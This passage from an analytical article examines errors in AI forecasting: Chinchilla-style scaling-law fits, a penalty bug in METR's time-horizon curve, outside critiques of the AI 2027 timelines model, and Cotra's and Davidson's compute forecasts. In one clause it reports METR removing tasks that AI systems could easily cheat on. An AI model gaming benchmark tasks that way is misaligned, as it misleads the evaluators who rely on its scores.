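Many developers use the second of Hoffmann's methods. They train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, plot the loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size. They repeat this for several budgets and extrapolate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers that use this method.

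The fitted parabola can put the lowest point in the wrong place because the true curve is only approximately a parabola. This happens when α and β differ, or when the sizes tested aren't centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free data generated from Chinchilla's formula. When the sizes ran from half to double the best one, the method underestimated the ideal amount of data by 0.3%. When they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the error was 5.1%. The exponent came out right in these tests because the error was the same at every budget. If the sizes tested drift further off centre as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too.

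Real experiments have noisy results and test lopsided ranges of model sizes, so the errors can be larger. Czech and colleagues refitted data that Meta had published for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The parabola method recommended about 60% more training data than fitting the full formula did. They estimate that following its recommendation would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). After they removed the off-centre and nearly flat experiments, the two methods almost agreed.

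The estimate assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that a chip costs $2 an hour. If so, the error changes how Meta should have divided its compute, but the benefit of correcting it is small compared with a bill of over $20 million. A 60% error wastes little compute because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.35, training on 60% too much data wastes about 7% of the compute. Making the model 12 times too large, as following Kaplan's adjusted law would have done at Chinchilla's budget, wastes about 85%.

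### What scaling-law papers leave out

The papers by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams are among the most influential in AI, yet outsiders didn't explain what was wrong with them until 2024. Less famous scaling laws get much less attention, and many would be hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, found that 23 don't describe how the researchers fitted the law and 15 don't explain how they counted compute or parameters. Only 19 of 42 papers came with any analysis code.

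The errors in the two famous papers came from these same details. Kaplan's team counted compute in a way that distorted the exponent, and Hoffmann's team had a fault in its fitting procedure. Readers can't check for either mistake in a paper that leaves out both details. The survey doesn't measure how many of the 51 laws are wrong.

### METR's curve and the penalty term

Time horizons depend on a fitted curve as well. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, usually with several attempts at each, and models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

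P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since a task of length t = h gives 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and is unrelated to the β in the scaling law. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the system has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, falling to 80% at about 1 hour 11 minutes. These values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any system METR had measured by 20 March 2026.

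METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the results, but until 3 March 2026 its code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which favoured shallower curves. Analysts sometimes add such a penalty deliberately to stop a curve from following noise, but METR calls this one a mistake in its note on the correction. METR fixed it by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker, so it no longer has any practical effect.

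A shallower curve lengthens the horizon of a strong system and shortens that of a weak one. Most of the tasks are easy for a strong system, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and the 50% point is at longer task lengths. Suppose a strong system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. With β = 0.6, its curve reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. Lowering β to 0.55 increases this to 12.4 hours. For a weak system that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the 50% point is at shorter task lengths, and the same change in β reduces it from 6 minutes to 4.8.

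Removing the mistaken penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. If horizons double every seven months, a 20% cut delays every later milestone by a little over two months. That delay would not change the decision of the legislature, the student or the foundation in the earlier examples.

The error may have mattered more to public opinion. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story published six days before the correction, describes the reaction to METR's latest results as close to panic. But a horizon of 12 hours instead of 15 would probably have alarmed people almost as much.

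### Other ways to estimate the same horizon

Finding one mistake prompted METR to test how much its other choices mattered. Several reasonable alternatives moved the horizons further than the mistake had:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
| Using a different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
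| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best systems, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent systems |
| Confidence interval | Often a factor of two in either direction |

The shape of the curve can lower a system's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the system's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's formula assumes that a capable system almost never fails a very short task. Opus 4.6 did fail a few, and the formula could fit those failures only with a shallower curve, which reaches 50% success at a longer task length. This is a model error, because the code does what METR intended but the formula doesn't describe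 how AI systems behave. Several alternatives predicted the results of left-out tasks about as well as METR's curve, and one that gave every system the same slope did slightly better.

The effect of private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the 40% drop shows how much a few tasks can affect one system's time horizon.

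The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and METR puts 80% of those estimates within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones with overestimated lengths. This inflates the horizons of the strongest systems, because those are the systems that succeed on these tasks.

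METR found that each reasonable choice generally kept the horizon within its confidence interval. But most of the changes move the estimate in the same direction, so they can add up. When METR used only private tasks and also allowed for errors in task lengths, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. At a seven-month doubling time, that moves a forecast eight months later, compared with two months for the penalty. None of these choices is clearly a mistake, so a forecaster who looked only for mistakes would have found the penalty, which had the smaller effect.

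### Whether the growth rate holds up

Forecasters who extrapolate the trend need both the latest time horizon and the doubling time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario called METR's benchmark the best one available for this purpose. An error in the latest horizon shifts every forecast date by the same number of months, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates more.

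The doubling time seems to be more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings that METR treats as exact. Counting the attempts in which people failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own checks lowered them. If the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of seven months, a 10% change would shift the projected date of a tenfold increase in the horizon by just over two months, and that of a thousandfold increase by seven months.

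ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, METR would underestimate how long the long tasks take an average expert, while its estimates for short tasks would be about right. The error would vary with task length, so the doubling time could be wrong too.

METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. By this estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons while the best systems were crossing that range may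 therefore reflect the tasks rather than faster progress. A forecaster can partly guard against this by fitting the trend only to horizons above 30 minutes, but that leaves fewer systems to fit.

METR has continued to correct the measure and limit its claims about it. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others because the instructions were confusing, AI systems could easily cheat, or the scoring code had errors. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Forecasts that start from the best current systems therefore rely on the least certain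 part of the trend.

The type of task matters more than any of these corrections. In January 2026 METR reported that AI systems' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required reading and operating a computer screen than on software tasks, partly because the systems had poor vision. If horizons double every seven months in both areas, screen-based work is three to four years behind software. A forecast of when AI will automate screen-based work would be too early by that much if it used the software trend, even if METR's curve fitted its own tasks perfectly.

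## Outside inspection of the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent. A timelines model with public code accompanied it. In June the physicist titotal criticised the model's structure, evidence and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Peter Johnson had already raised some of the same problems online. The modellers accepted some points, rejected others, and reported how many months the corrections moved the forecast, which is rare for an AI timelines model.

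### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their first method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes. The doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Each forecaster then guesses how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of task. Jurkovic's median guess is 1.5 months of work. Lifland's is ten years, partly because real projects lack the clear feedback that METR's tasks provide. With steady doubling, Lifland's numbers give:

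> Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes. That is 16.3 doublings, which take 16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months.

The simulation adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. It also shortens the wait because AI speeds up research in the meantime. It repeats this calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from each forecaster's ranges.

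The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. They then add time for AI to handle the longer tasks, larger codebases, vaguer instructions, simultaneous projects and company-specific skills of real work, for it to become cheaper and faster, and for any gaps they had overlooked. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median guesses for these gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

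| Median arrival, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | Aug 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | Dec 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The second row spans five years even though everyone used the same structure.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave only a 45% chance to steady doubling. He gave another 45% to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slowing curve. On the faster curve, n doublings take

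4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The 16.3 doublings to a ten-year horizon now take 37 months instead of 73. Any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the horizon is infinite after 45 months.

This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would need about 36 more doublings, which would take more than 13 extra years at a steady pace but only eight extra months on the faster curve. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

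Johnson argued that this curve largely determines the median. If nearly all of the 45% of runs that use it finish before the others, the median is reached when another 5% of all runs finish, which is about the fastest ninth of the steady-doubling runs. He objected that the modellers stated such an influential assumption mainly in a table and published no tests of how much the result depended on it.

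The modellers originally gave three weak reasons for the curve, none of which supports the specific figure of 10%. The first was that horizons had recently been growing faster, but this rested on few data points and could have been a temporary burst or a new steady rate. The second was that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one day to two, which may not be true of AI. The third, in a footnote, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. This counts against the curve, because shorter delays make progress between public releases look faster than it is, and the modellers later withdrew the argument.

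Ord's point about takeoff equations applies here too: the infinite horizon comes from the family of curves the modellers chose. To illustrate this, titotal fitted METR's data with two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit about equally well, but one reaches infinity by 2030, when the other has a horizon of a few months. A wider comparison gives dates for six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust:

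| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

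The critique endorses none of these curves and doesn't treat them as equally likely. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees on this point. The data can't show which curve is right, so the choice has to rest on other arguments.

### Where the code and the write-up differed

The write-up of the second method shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI will reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. The simulation draws the date from ranges the forecasters entered, not from this curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve was also weak evidence, because the modellers had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. If they had assumed 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5.

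At first titotal called the omission of the typed-in ranges a falsehood. After finding the ranges in a table, titotal apologised and maintained only that the write-up was misleading. The modellers clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of their next model.

A graph on the AI 2027 website had separate errors. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. While preparing their reply, the modellers found that the code behind the graph didn't produce the 15% curve either. These errors didn't affect the forecast, but readers had been comparing new AI systems with the graph to judge whether the forecast was on track.

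Other people had looked at the code without finding most of these problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes an earlier inspection of the simulation. The inspector distrusted the faster curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was and overlooked several other problems. This fits the spreadsheet experiments, in which even experienced inspectors missed many errors.

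### The interpolation bug

The most clear-cut error concerned how much AI speeds up research before superhuman coders arrive. Lifland estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. The code had to fill in the values between. Lifland meant it to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but it interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway there, the two versions give:

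> Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
>
> Actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The modellers assumed that algorithms and computing power each account for half of AI progress, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. Overall progress at the halfway point should therefore have been (1.87 + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4 times the 2024 pace, but the code calculated it as 2.0 times.

This mistake has a larger effect when more progress is required. With Lifland's median inputs, the faster curve requires about 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which takes 21 months under the faulty formula and 27 under the intended one. Steady doubling requires about 77 months of progress, which takes 40 months under the faulty formula and 50 under the intended one. In the full simulation, fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

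A backtest revealed the bug. When titotal ran the model backwards, AI's multiplier fell below 1, implying that early AI tools had made researchers slower than having none. In the distant past it approached zero, so overall progress ran at half speed. The faster curve also fit METR's past measurements poorly. From outside, the equation looked like a bad choice, and titotal criticised it on that basis. Only Lifland could say that he had meant to write a different one, because the original write-up wasn't precise enough to show what he intended. Spreadsheet auditors often face the same problem.

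After the fix, the faster curve matches past horizons much better and steady doubling matches them worse. The AI Futures Project says the faster curve's good match was luck, because nobody had run a backtest before publication. It also warns against relying too heavily on backtests when the only record is one noisy trend that combines three different sets of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, likewise thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. But this backtest revealed a bug that running the model backwards for a few minutes would probably have exposed before publication.

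Lifland later found a mistake in the second method too, in a part that titotal had mostly not addressed. When estimating how long it would take to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast, he had confused two ways of counting cost and speed. His median estimate was 6.9 months (about 0.6 years). According to a note that he and Jurkovic added in December 2025, correct reasoning would have given 0.7 years from one data source and 1.9 years from another.

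### The missing diminishing returns

The largest correction changed an assumption the modellers hadn't noticed they were making. In the original model, if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In practice, the easier discoveries tend to come first. After Johnson's criticisms, Lifland assumed instead that each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress.

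The difference is large. Suppose total research effort doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles the rate at which researchers work. Under the old assumption, they make two years' progress every year from then on. Under the new one, total effort eventually reaches twice what it would have been. That is one extra doubling, so AI's help adds one year's progress in total.

This change alone moved the first method's median 13 months later. It was part of a May 2025 update in which Johnson had suggested or inspired every change. The full update moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. Adding the nine months for the interpolation bug gives the first method a corrected median of November 2029.

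Johnson also argued that the modellers had counted some evidence twice, because AI's help with research might already explain the recent speed-up in time horizons that they used to justify the faster curve. Johnson's other criticism was that the simulated AI researchers never ran short of chips for experiments. The May update didn't correct this, but the team's next model did.

### What the modellers defended

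The AI Futures Project had offered bounties for criticism and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It accepts that the original model contained a few outright errors, but thinks they don't make it a bad model.

It also rejects the main criticism of the faster curve, and now says that the curve deserved more than a 45% chance. It argues that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal objected that even a thousand-year horizon would take a superintelligence. But the AI gets time and computing power in proportion to the task, so it only has to match what a person could do in a thousand years.

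This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, provided that the AI's success rate stays above 80% however long the task is. It is much weaker evidence about when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland tested the constant 10% against his own intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. By his own estimates, then, the constant 10% makes the curve accelerate too much at first and too little later.

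The team replied to the point about nanoseconds that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings become quicker as AI improves, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds must be at a much earlier and slower point on the same curve, so its first doubling should take longer than 4.5 months. This is reasonable, but it means the starting horizon and the doubling time aren't independent inputs. The original write-up didn't explain that someone who updates the model with a newly measured horizon also has to reconsider the doubling time.

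titotal and the AI Futures Project also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal argues that people shouldn't base major decisions on models that lack both a strong theoretical justification and a good match with past data, and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid relying on a timeline. For example, someone who starts law school without thinking about AI implicitly assumes that it won't transform the profession soon. The project compares its scenario to military war games, which are useful even though they can't predict a war, and argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

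This case is poor evidence that the model improved on intuition, though the reply is right that ignoring the question amounts to a forecast. Lifland's overall median was 2030, because he suspected that factors left out of the model would mostly cause delays. His median was closer to the corrected result (November 2029) than the published result (August 2027) was. The model was more useful for giving critics something specific to correct, which an unexplained guess of 2030 would not have done.

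A footnote in the reply also contains an error. It uses the 26-minute horizon measured for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to estimate how fast horizons had doubled since the timelines model's publication on 1 April. The calculation uses 3.2 months between those dates instead of 4.2, which gives a doubling time of about four months instead of 5.3. The team says this evidence wasn't the main basis for its updated estimate of 5.5 to 6 months, and the corrected figure is closer to that estimate.

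### Which claims the corrections overturned

The points in dispute range from a plain coding mistake to differences of opinion about the future. The effects below are for the first method with Lifland's inputs:

| Point | Kind | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI's speed-up interpolated wrongly | Bug | 9 months later |
| No diminishing returns to research | Unsupported assumption | 13 months later |
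| Faster curve starts immediately or never | Unsupported assumption | 5 months later |
| Share of progress due to software treated as certain | Unsupported assumption | 3 months later |
| The 10% treated as certain | Unsupported assumption | 1 month later |
| Website graph drawn with the wrong curve | Bug | None |
| RE-Bench curve missing from the simulation | Unclear write-up | None |
| How much weight the faster curve deserves | Disagreement | Unresolved |
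| How closely a model should match past data | Disagreement | Unresolved |

(The separate effects don't add up exactly to the total, partly because each comes from a limited number of random runs.)

In this model, how much an error mattered had little to do with how obvious it was. Leaving out diminishing returns mattered more than the bug, although the code worked as intended. In the terms used for risk estimates, the omission was a model error and the bug was a calculation error. Treating the 10% as certain looked like a serious fault to titotal, but correcting it made almost no difference.

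Together, all the corrections cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The 2027 date therefore remained plausible, which was the main claim the scenario's authors wanted the model to support. The 30% still depends on the faster curve, and the figure would be lower without it.

The bug alone was decisive for the claims that a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027 and that the median was in 2027. Correcting it delays the median by nine months, from August 2027 to about May 2028. But only the first method gave Lifland a median in 2027, and he never held that view overall.

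Suppose a programmer would retrain only if superhuman coders were more likely than not to exist by the end of 2027, while a government would draw up an emergency plan if the chance were above 10%. The corrections should change the programmer's decision but not the government's.

### The successor model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods in late December 2025. It still extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then tracks "research taste", the ability to choose and learn from experiments, until AI can do all AI research. Its simulation starts in 2012, so users can compare its output with what happened.

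With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's faster curve had led to a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gives December 2031. The team attributes this delay of about five years to the following changes:

| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 80% horizons grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other revised inputs | About 0.4 years | Mostly judgement |
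| AI helps research less before superhuman coders arrive | About 2 years | Corrected errors and judgement |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year | Revised projection |
| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year | Factor previously left out |

New measurements of time horizons explain only about an eighth of the delay. The two years in the third row reflect the diminishing returns, the interpolation bug and a more cautious judgement about early AI tools, but the team doesn't give a full breakdown. Corrected errors therefore account for between a few months and two years of the delay, or up to three years if the missing experiment costs count as an error. The measurements also contained errors from METR's fitting code, which METR didn't correct until March 2026.

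The new model also needed a correction soon after publication. On 8 January 2026 the team fixed a problem in its comparison with the old model. The fix moved the new forecast for superhuman coders slightly later and slightly slowed the predicted growth of AI capability after that point.

The conclusion about takeoff changed more fundamentally. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, once AI had automated AI research, each doubling of its contribution took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Even an endless series of such doublings would take only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 times as long as the first. With the new model's median inputs, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last, so taste alone would not produce runaway growth. Doublings still get quicker in 38% of the simulations. The reversal comes mainly from a new way of estimating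 how fast AI's research taste improves, so it is more a change of method than a corrected mistake.

Lifland now explicitly allows for hidden errors. He moved his overall median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and limitations and a possible shortage of training data. He allows less for unknown mistakes than he did in 2025 because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar allowance for hidden errors, but Lifland moved the date later because he himself expects the things missing from his model to cause delays.

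The disputed curve still matters more than most of the corrected errors. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, replaced it with steady doubling in the new model and kept his other inputs, the date for fully automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Steady doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent trend, gave 2030.

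## Compute-based forecasts compared with later data

The AI 2027 forecast is too recent for there to be much data to check it against. Two older compute-based forecasts, from 2020 and 2023, have inputs that can be checked against several years of data. Both assumed that effective compute would grow much more slowly than it has. This error was big enough to move the forecast dates by years, but it explains less of the change in people's expectations than the best-known account suggests.

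### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020. She asked when some project could afford the compute to train a transformative model, one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so she used the human brain as a guide and made six guesses, the "biological anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets them out:

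| Anchor | Training takes as much compute as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network needs if up to 17 minutes of experience shows whether a change helped | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain needs if it has one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network needs if it takes up to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
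| Long horizon | The brain-sized network needs if it takes up to 32 years of experience | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. (Her horizons concern how much experience an AI system needs in training, and are unrelated to METR's time horizons.)

These amounts assume 2020 algorithms. To find out when a project could afford them, Cotra projected three trends. After a rapid rise until 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Together these make effective compute grow by

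1.41 × 1.32 × (1.26 to 1.41) ≈ 2.4 to 2.6 times a year

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* noted that Open Philanthropy called the 169-page report informal, though it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, the three trends continue at the same pace regardless of what AI can do. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy adds feedback from AI's abilities to these trends. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks. This automation speeds up research on both chips and software, and it also makes the economy larger, which helps pay for bigger training runs.

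Davidson used the same range of compute requirements as Cotra, but his median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 under her framework. The ten-year difference is partly due to feedback. He also allowed more spending on the largest training run and assumed developers could reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run their AI systems.

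### Expected and observed growth

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, compared expected growth of 2.5-fold a year with observed growth of about 12-fold.

| Growth per year | Alexander, expected | Alexander, observed | Crox, expected | Crox, observed |
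|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4–5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

(The expected figures for physical compute are the totals divided by the figures for algorithms. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

Both observed figures come from Epoch AI's data and differ only in the estimate of physical compute. Alexander multiplied the growth in spending, compute per dollar and length of training runs to get 3.6, while Crox used Epoch AI's headline growth rate for training compute.

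The expected figures differ more, probably because neither forecaster assumed a constant rate, so a single figure for expected growth depends on which years it covers. Crox took his from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model. But Cotra expected a burst of spending before 2025, and in Davidson's report effective compute grows about fivefold a year early in takeoff and 2.5-fold a year later.

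The largest error in both comparisons is in the forecasts of algorithmic progress. Measured in orders of magnitude, it accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's figures and a little over half in Crox's. Alexander thinks the forecasters did well on spending and chip prices but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra's forecast of spending growth may also prove wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, while Cotra assumed a factor of 1.4 from 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the companies' totals include the cost of running AI for customers, not just the largest training run. Still, there is little sign of the slowdown she expected.

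### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

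She then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

This adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. The study itself accounts for the other 70%, since even without the adjustment, growth of 1.7 times a year is far below 3.0.

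Alexander attributes the study's low figure to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already made most of the available gains, whereas the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. This is probably only part of the explanation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later study of image recognition, by Erdil and Besiroglu, which found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, almost as fast as the 8.4 months it gives for language models. The 95% interval for image recognition is 4 to 25 months, which includes the older figure of 16. Six systems were too few to estimate the rate precisely, even for image recognition.

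Davidson's low figure is harder to justify, because he wrote in his report that software was already doubling in quality about once a year. The original settings that Crox lists for the interactive model imply that software quality improves by only about 23% a year, or slightly more with population growth. In those settings, research inputs grow 18% a year, plus population growth, and each doubling of inputs brings 1.25 doublings of software quality (1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23).

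### Why errors in growth compound

Alexander puts the distance from the largest training run of 2020 to Cotra's target at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The same calculation as in the late-2032 compute sketch gives these arrival dates for that distance, and for requirements ten times smaller and larger:

| Growth per year | 11 orders | 12 orders | 13 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
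| 2.5 times | 2048 | 2050 | 2053 |
| 3.6 times | 2040 | 2042 | 2043 |
| 10.7 times | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by one to two and a half years. Assuming that effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year when it grows by 10.7 moves the date by ten years. The error in the requirement stays at a factor of ten, but the error in growth compounds each year. Projected effective compute is therefore too low by a factor of 3 after one year, 230 after five and more than 50,000 after ten.

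Cotra also made a mistake of the milder kind. In 2022 she found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. At the growth rate she assumed, correcting this makes the forecast date about two and a half years earlier.

A large enough error in the compute requirement can still matter more. The medians of Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, a range that would take 33 years to cover if compute grew 2.5-fold each year.

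### What the corrections do to the date

Crox corrected two inputs to Davidson's model, first separately and then together. The interactive version originally put full automation of the economy in 2040.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| How much AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The estimate of current automation is mostly judgement, whereas the growth figures are measured. Crox guessed that AI systems from 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox put the 2024 systems at around 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² instead of the original 10³⁶. This 5,000-fold reduction moves the date further than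 the new growth figures do.

Better growth data alone moved Davidson's model only to late 2034, even with faster growth in both physical compute and algorithms. Crox entered the growth figures conservatively, so less conservative ones might give an earlier date. His 2030 forecast is an average across several scenarios, all of which also use a new estimate of current automation. Alexander instead writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

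In Cotra's own model there was another obstacle, because she put a ceiling on algorithmic gains. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, better algorithms could cut the 2020 requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. Take the 12 orders of magnitude again, with algorithms supplying no more than three of them:

| Assumptions | Arrival |
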